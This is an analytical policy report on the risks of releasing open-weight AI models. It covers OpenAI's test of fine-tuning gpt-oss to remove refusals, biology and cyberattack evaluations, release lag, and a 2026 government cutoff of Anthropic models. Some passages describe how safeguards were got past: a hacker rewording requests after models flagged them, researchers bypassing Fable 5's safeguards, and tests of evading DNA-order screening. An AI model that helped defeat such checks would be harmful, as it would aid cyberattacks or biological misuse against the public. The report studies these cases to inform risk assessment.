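*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a harmful version of it. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Their first round of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology, using a web browser, and another on security puzzles.

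The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The harmful version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other in-house biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

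The security training made little difference. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and OpenAI released it.

This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, because it allowed for what an attacker could do after downloading the model. But the comparison with other open models was uneven, because OpenAI did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking the same harmful training. With that training, they would probably have scored higher, and the lead of gpt-oss would probably have been smaller.

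In other respects the test may have understated the danger. The training data were limited, the software around the model was simple, and most test questions were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter. A score near o3's is reassuring only if OpenAI set the "High" level correctly. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of adversarial training test before release.

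### What tests of the 2026 models found

The American developer Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) when it released the Beam model that November. The report compares 13 open-weight models on newer versions of SecureBio's tests. The expert figures below are reference points from biologists, many of whom answered only questions in their own fields.

| Subject of the test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model | Beam's place |
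|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| Virology laboratory practice | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Joint 3rd |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 1st |

Beam's scores are typical of open models and far above those of the experts. Reflection gives more weight to the comparison with other open models, and calls Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". On the pathogen test, even the lowest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. These are written tests, though, and someone with the right answer may still be unable to carry out the experiment.

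Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tried them out. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total.

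The trial is too small to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. If one novice in ten could write a serious plan with a certain model, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time. All the participants had an AI model, so the trial could not measure what either model added to ordinary internet access. And because one capable attacker could do the damage, the participant who scored 56 deserves more attention than the average score or the eight participants who scored nothing.

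Refusals further complicate the comparison. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam's users may have done worse partly because the model refused to help them, a safeguard that an attacker could remove with further training.

A better trial would compare people using AI with people using only the internet, and have both groups do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this, randomly assigning novices to one group or the other for five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Such trials are slow, and by the time this one was published, the mid-2025 models it tested were already well behind the newest open models.

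Government testers have rarely measured what attackers gain from a model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Its evaluation of Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute, covered only cyberattacks.

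Some defences do not depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology exercises for AI agents, recommends strengthening that screening. It also suggests limiting some capabilities to vetted researchers, which a developer cannot do with a model that anyone can download. AI may also help attackers evade screening. In Reflection's runs of an ABC-Bench exercise on getting simulated orders past such checks, Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% and Beam 27.9%. The exercise had only ten cases and nobody ordered any DNA, so these results are weak evidence of whether the models could get orders past real suppliers.

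### Documented misuse, demonstrations and forecasts

Claims about misuse often mix what people have done with what a model did in a test. People have used AI to make sexual abuse imagery and, according to Bengio and colleagues, to carry out scams, fraud and blackmail. AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

Those reports cover AI in general, so without further detail they cannot be counted as evidence against open models. Companies can report on their own services because they see how customers use them, but nobody has comparable records for downloaded models. A shortage of reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid them. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found open-weight models altered specifically for malicious tasks. Someone clearly thought these models worth making, but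 their existence does not show how many people they have harmed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models during an internal test that went wrong, so it is not an example of criminals using an open model.

Demonstrations show that a model can do something under stated conditions. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial way in. The biology scores are also demonstrations, but narrower ones, because they measure knowledge that an attacker would still have to apply.

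The claim that open models will soon enable an amateur to cause an epidemic is a forecast, as is the warning by Wallace and colleagues that even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued. Forecasts can justify precautions, particularly for biological weapons, because the first documented case could be a catastrophe. But a government that restricts a model because of a forecast should say so and specify which test result would change its decision.

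### When the baseline keeps moving

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that if developers compare each new model with the best open model already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Eight releases that each add four points would all pass, and the last would score 32 points above the starting level. With a limit of *t* points per release, *n* releases can raise the score by *n* × *t* points, so the rule does not cap the total increase.

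Published assessments already form a chain in which one open model becomes part of the baseline for later ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and accepted a possible small increase in biological capability. Meta then included gpt-oss among the comparisons for Code World Model, a programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) judges open release unlikely to add catastrophic risk because the model scored at or below similar open models. Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss and much newer models such as Kimi K3.

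The best available model changes quickly. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 had taken that position, though it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June, CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from any country, and in July Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tests. The baseline could therefore change while a developer is completing a six-month assessment.

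Estimating what one release adds is still useful because, if several equally capable models are already in circulation, withholding another does very little to hinder attackers and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Even then, the release may give attackers some help, since a model with the same test scores might be cheaper to run or easier to alter.

The objection is usually answered by adding a baseline that does not move with each release. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and OpenAI's "High" level is one attempt at a fixed baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It says that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argues that these models need a different margin of safety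 because most safeguards are unavailable after release.

Deciding where to draw the line is the hard part. If governments had drawn it at expert performance on SecureBio's pathogen test, it would now rule out every model in Reflection's comparison, even though most novices in Reflection's trial produced nothing of value. A line based on what novices can achieve in a laboratory would reflect the actual danger more closely, but testing against it takes months and costs far more than a written exam.

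For each dangerous capability, developers could publish both the change since the best previous open model and the total change in open models since a fixed date, such as the end of 2024. The first figure shows what withholding the new model would achieve. If the second is large, approving another small increase requires some reason to think that defences have kept up, such as evidence that DNA suppliers now catch more of the dangerous orders they receive.

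## Comparing attack and defence over time

A capable model speeds up the work of both attackers and defenders, so its effect on safety depends partly on who can use it first and how much they get done before everyone else can use it.

### When publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions under which publishing AI research, including a model's weights, reduces misuse. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. They gain most if they can use a method but could not have invented it. For published weights, this group includes people who understand the technology but cannot afford to train a model.

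Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if enough of them then work on a remedy, and if a good remedy exists and spreads easily. Ordinary software flaws meet these conditions well. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw, and many programs update themselves. Security researchers therefore tend to publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to respond.

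Other weaknesses are much harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Research on uranium enrichment favours attack even more, since it helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can imitate people. They described criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The trick worked because people recognise callers by their voices, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor the calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe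 tentatively concluded that publication would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

A model that finds software flaws is a mixed case, because most of the flaws it exposes can be repaired. But a maintainer who is notified of one flaw knows what to repair, whereas releasing the model lets anyone look for thousands of flaws that no maintainer has heard of. The closest equivalent to warning the software's maker first is to let defenders use the model for a while before the public can.

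### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens if attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them, and defenders enough to find *D*. Each side finds a random selection, and defenders repair whatever they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is then:

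min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share that defenders have missed. The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. Its last column instead assumes that defenders repair only half of what they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half |
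|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

When effort is low, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Past the halfway point, defenders have found so many that attackers increasingly find flaws that defenders have already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps along its border where an invader can concentrate, while a large enough one can cover the whole border.

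Defenders lose the later benefit if they are slow to repair flaws. When they repair half or less of the flaws they find, attackers gain whenever both sides search more, until both have found everything. In early figures from Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had so far repaired well under half of the serious flaws reported to them.

Real programs differ from this model in ways that could help either side. AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders because they can repair the flaws that attackers also find. But programmers keep adding new flaws, which helps attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated searching would clearly favour defence only if defenders could find most of the flaws in their software, and find them faster than new ones appeared. They considered the short-term effect ambiguous.

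Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the think tank CNAS, leaves open the related question of whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one does. If it does, defenders who have the stronger model can fix any flaws that a later open model would reveal. But weaker models may sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, as happens among human researchers. In that case, attackers will find some flaws that even defenders with early access have missed.

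### Time to prepare

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of moving first as a separate subject and set it aside. That advantage matters a great deal for open models, because so far a capability has usually appeared in a closed model some months before an open one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval, the release lag, an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

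Toner's argument starts from two opposite trends in cost. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments could keep track of the few organisations able to train the most advanced models. But to keep a fixed ability scarce, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, they would have to monitor more people and machines every year, and the monitoring would become more intrusive and less effective.

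Toner would therefore use the lag to prepare, for instance by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best available models into defensive software and planning for recovery from large attacks. Modest delays to open release and earlier forecasts of which abilities are coming would give more time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also urge measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread, because restriction gets harder as more developers can build advanced models. Withers suggests that a developer first use a powerful tool on the most critical code, then release it widely after the owners have made repairs.

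Toner warns that the lag may be too short for all this. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would give defenders little or no warning.

Some defences take far longer than others. A software company can repair its own product within days of learning about a flaw. The measures Toner lists against engineered diseases include broader vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, most of which would take years. A six-month lag might make a big difference to the security of a web browser but almost none to a country's vaccine supply.

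### How far open models lag in cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that performed about as well. It measures how far the open-weight models lag by the time between release dates.

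One part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

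The other part used simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI published detailed results for one of them, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
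|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best, which agrees fairly well with CAISI's estimate of about eight months.

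The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the $1.19 run made less progress than the $85 one. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' services, so its costs may have differed.

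Low model prices can help both attackers and defenders. Withers feared that the rising cost of running the best models would favour attackers, because a defender has to examine every part of a system while an attacker can concentrate on one. Cheap open models ease that problem for defenders who can use them, but they also let attackers try more targets. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, both sides increase their effort, which helps defenders only if they can keep up with the repairs.

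### Limits of the July study

The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. A model that does well there might fail against a well-defended bank. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to compare. When a model stalled, testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. The study also covered only cyberattacks, so it does not show that the same lag applies in biology.

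Other limits of the testing may have made the open models look weaker than they are. AISI did little to adapt its test setup to them, and an attacker with time and a particular aim might get more out of them. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, the testers asked again.

Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in cyberattack ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, a lag of four months, but was still well short of the best closed models by then. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the April advances.

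### The Kimi results

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, closed part of the gap. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' separate safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

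The difference was starker when the testers gave models known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code they like, for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar gap. Kimi K3 solved part of a set of long exercises that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were still clearly better at continuing an operation after setbacks.

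Five months later, an open model had caught up with the closed models of the early summer. AISI's December paper, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published its weights in November, so the open model lagged by about four months as a service and five as a download. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", while the ability available to anyone had risen.

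*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the individual results. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be chance, but the results are enough to show that the models are in the same range. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. These networks had no human defenders either.

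Neither model could complete the hardest network, Zero Energy, although AISI had reported a week earlier that two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level of ability in 2027. Defenders therefore know roughly when to be ready, but the lag does little to help those who cannot use the best models in the meantime.

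### A worked example of early access

An example with invented numbers can separate the effect of a longer lag from the effect of giving more defenders access during it. Suppose all defenders start with the same number of flaws. A share *a* of them can use the closed model from the start, and they repair half of their remaining flaws every *h* months. The others repair nothing until an open model of the same ability arrives, *L* months later. On that day, the share of all flaws still exposed is:

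*a* × 2^(−*L*/*h*) + (1 − *a*)

The first part covers what remains among defenders with early access, and the second covers everyone else. The results below assume that *h* is three months.

| Defenders with early access | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% |
| 90% | 46% | 19% |

When only 30% of defenders have access, six extra months reduce exposure by 9 percentage points. Raising access to 90% reduces it by 36 points without any extra delay. In this example, a delay helps only defenders who have access, so with 30% access, exposure can never fall below 70%, however long the delay lasts. With 90% access, the same six months reduce exposure by 27 points. A government that wants a delay to protect people should therefore first ask which defenders will have access during it.

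The speed of repair also matters. If defenders need six months to repair half of their flaws, 90% access and a four-month lag leave 67% of flaws exposed instead of 46%. If a defence takes two years to get halfway, as some preparations against disease might, 90% access and a ten-month lag would still leave 77% of the work undone.

The share *a* should count everyone who receives repairs, including people who never use the model, so a restricted-access programme with 200 members may benefit far more than 200 defenders.

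The example leaves out several things that would change the figures. Attackers may already have other models, stolen passwords or relevant skills, so some will use the exposed flaws before the open copy arrives. A repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the maintainer fixed. Withers reports that this typically took days or weeks in 2025 and was getting faster. People who have not installed an update may be in more danger after it is published than before. Installing every update immediately is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption.

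Harm is not proportional to the number of security flaws, because an intruder may need only one way into a network. A hospital that has repaired nine of its ten serious flaws could still lose its records.

The example also stops on the day of release, when defenders without early access get a capable model. If they then repaired flaws at the same pace as the others, exposure in the first case would fall from 82% to 41% within three months, although attackers would also have the model during that time. This reduction is a benefit of open release, and for organisations that no programme will admit, open release may be the only way to start.

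### Whether restricting closed models is pointless

Uren (June 2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress has made keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to concentrate on better security instead of export bans and stronger guardrails.

Uren's main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got round each flag with milder wording. Uren thinks an open model such as Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same help. That is plausible, given how well open models score, though nobody repeated the attacks with one.

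The case is good evidence that refusals on a generally available model do not stop a determined user. It is much weaker evidence against restricting who can use a model. As Uren points out, a security tester and a criminal can make the same request, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the user. Vetting is meant to provide that knowledge, but this hacker used products that anyone could buy.

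Uren was also early, since in June the best open model was stopping around step 11 of a network attack that some closed models could finish. An open model that matched Mythos 5 became available for download only in November. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, so if the Preview was no stronger than Mythos 5, they had about seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. The newest closed models are ahead again on the hardest network.

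Uren is right that nobody is likely to keep a given ability out of circulation for many years, and Toner would agree. But temporary restriction complements better security by giving people time to improve it. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the lag would have been zero. In the worked example, a lag of zero leaves 100% of flaws exposed on the day of release, however many defenders were waiting to start.

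For individual publications, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that restraint makes no difference because a competitor will soon publish something similar. They suggest that researchers ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The lag exists because several leading developers have kept their weights private at the same time. But one company's restraint does not bind its competitors, so a developer deciding alone should expect to gain a few months at most and plan its work with defenders around that.

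The value of a restriction also depends on whom it shuts out. Martin reports that the American export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Such an order shuts out foreign hospitals and software maintainers as well as foreign attackers. If it cut the share of defenders with early access from 90% to 30%, exposure after a four-month lag would rise from 46% to 82%. No delay to attackers, however long, could bring exposure back to 46% while 70% of defenders remained shut out.

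## Judging whether shared access protects against cut-off and concentrated control

Anyone who has saved a model's weights can keep running it after the developer closes their account, goes bankrupt or is ordered by its government to cut off access. Supporters of open models therefore regard shared access as a form of security, apart from its effects on attackers and defenders. A hospital that sorts scans with AI is less vulnerable if nobody abroad can switch the model off. Supporters also make the political argument that when many people hold capable models, a few companies and their home governments have less power over everyone else.

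Governments usually discuss this as AI sovereignty. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, suggests that most of them want enough control to act in their own interest rather than complete self-sufficiency, which few people think feasible. According to the memo, they are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with a domestic fallback, which could be an adapted open model.

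A saved copy helps in some situations and is a disadvantage in others.

| What happens | Users of a closed service | Users of saved weights on their own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government ends access | They lose the model at once | They keep the model |
| The developer stops publishing weights | Nothing changes | They keep the old model but get no successor |
| The users' own servers fail | They can still reach the model from other devices | They lose the model until they find other servers |
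| Someone discovers a serious flaw in the model | The developer can repair it for everyone | They have to find and install a remedy themselves |

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company shut the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

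Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic is defending its own product here, but if its tests were sound, attackers could already get the capabilities described in the report by downloading an open-weight model, so the order did not keep those capabilities from them.

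American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a group of them that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The group included more than 100 organisations, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including the foreign ones, when Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

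The order affected foreign users unevenly. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the British member of parliament Al Carns names hospitals, companies and researchers that suddenly lost Fable 5, but the article gives no example of a service that failed as a result. In *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, Forrester considers serious damage unlikely because the models were only days old and few firms had built anything important on them.

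Security teams probably had more to lose. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban reached cyber defenders in partner countries. Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) reports that Japanese and South Korean institutions were among those that had received Mythos through Glasswing. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Glasswing members could keep using the older Mythos Preview, so they lost less.

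The June case shows that a government can cut off a leading model overnight, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a cutoff does. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year could be far worse. The risk continued after July. Fortune (2026) described what remained as essentially a licensing regime for the most advanced models.

### What could have replaced the lost models

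For most customers, the easiest replacement was another closed model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and so did its competitors' models. Open weights would matter more if a government restricted several American developers at once, a possibility Gordon raises.

A strong open model happened to appear during the cut-off. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 the day after the order and published the weights under a permissive licence on 16 June, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives results for GLM-5.2 and the two Claude models on two tests, one of business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations, and one of fine-tuning other models.

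| Model | Business documents (rating) | Fine-tuning other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,587 | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,356 | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,266 | 34.3% |

If the document ratings follow the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 in about 86% of direct comparisons, and Opus 4.8 would beat it in about 63%. Willison notes that GLM-5.2 also ranked second to Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages. A company that had lost Fable 5 could therefore have done much of its office work and programming with an open model, though often less well.

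No open model could replace Mythos 5 until Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download in November. Open models were least useful to the foreign security teams, who had the strongest case for needing a replacement.

Even a suitable replacement takes time to install and test. Models behave differently, so an instruction that works with one may fail with another. Forrester advises companies to record which models each of their products depends on and to test substitutes before they need them. Suppose a team loses its model for 19 days, as Fable 5's users did, and its backup can do 70% of the work. The team loses about seven working days of output if it can switch in two days, and about 14 if switching takes 12.

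A team without its own machines can get some of the same protection by paying a host. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through a single marketplace, so a customer could move from one to another. But a government can give orders to every host in its territory. Nolan cites EU figures showing that 70% of the bloc's cloud computing comes from outside it. A European ministry running a downloaded Chinese model in an American company's data centre could still lose access to it there if the US government ordered the company to cut off service.

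Developers told The Information that the withdrawal had hurt them and that they were taking more interest in open models. But fear of another cut-off only partly explains the growing use of open models after June. Coinbase's chief executive said the company was trying GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7 to hold down spending.

### The open letter of 24 July

A month later, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. About 270 organisations responded with Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks for cheaper computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared data and testing tools.

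The signatories argue that open weights let schools, factories and small firms use advanced AI without paying for the most expensive model each time. Customers can keep their data and what they build, and can change suppliers. The signatories also write that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Open weights also let more people look for faults in a model. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

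Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policies it recommends. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that open models run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, while Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers to run open models. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify buy AI and would like it to be cheaper. Reflection, Mistral and Hugging Face have built their businesses around open models. Non-profits such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI also signed, as did OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models. These interests do not refute the letter, but its security claims need outside support because it offers no figures or test results. In June, one order removed two models from every customer at once, which supports the letter's claim about single points of failure.

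Anthropic, which did not sign, replied within days. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker competition, so its agreement is some evidence that these benefits are real.

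The disagreement was about safety. Anthropic doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, it fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

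A government can accept the letter's case on competition and still refuse to allow the release of a particular model. A small model that summarises medical notes gives a hospital independence without raising the same questions as a model that can attack networks.

### How far open weights spread power

Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' working use of AI through online services, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection. The figure probably leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. Even so, a few suppliers can change prices or rules for many customers.

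Open weights weaken concentrated control by letting several companies offer the same model. When nine companies run it, none can charge much more than the rest or forbid a lawful use that the others allow. The seller of a closed model faces competition from other models, but nobody else can offer its model without its permission.

Shared access offers less protection against concentrated control of the newest models, because their developers can use them for months before an open model catches up. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its army and police. Publishing other models would not deprive the state of that one. Outsiders with good open models would be less helpless against such a state, but their models would still be behind.

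Running models at scale also takes many chips. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, told Fortune that he feared a world with "two hegemons who each control part" of it. Open weights give other countries more choice about which models to run, but little influence over who can run them at scale.

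For many purposes, a country may not need the newest model. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, questions whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race, and wants Europe to build smaller, more efficient models. The Stanford memo suggests that governments work out which tasks a "good enough" model can do and which require the best available. A good enough model can probably answer letters about parking permits, but finding unknown flaws in a power grid's software probably requires the best. For that kind of work, the memo says there is a case for negotiated access to closed models. It also warns that many governments do not trust American promises of access, and the events of June are unlikely to have increased that trust.

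### Dependence on a few publishers

Existing copies of open models remain usable, but developers could stop releasing new ones. Chinese models made up 41% of model downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than American models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, though downloads are a poor measure of actual use.

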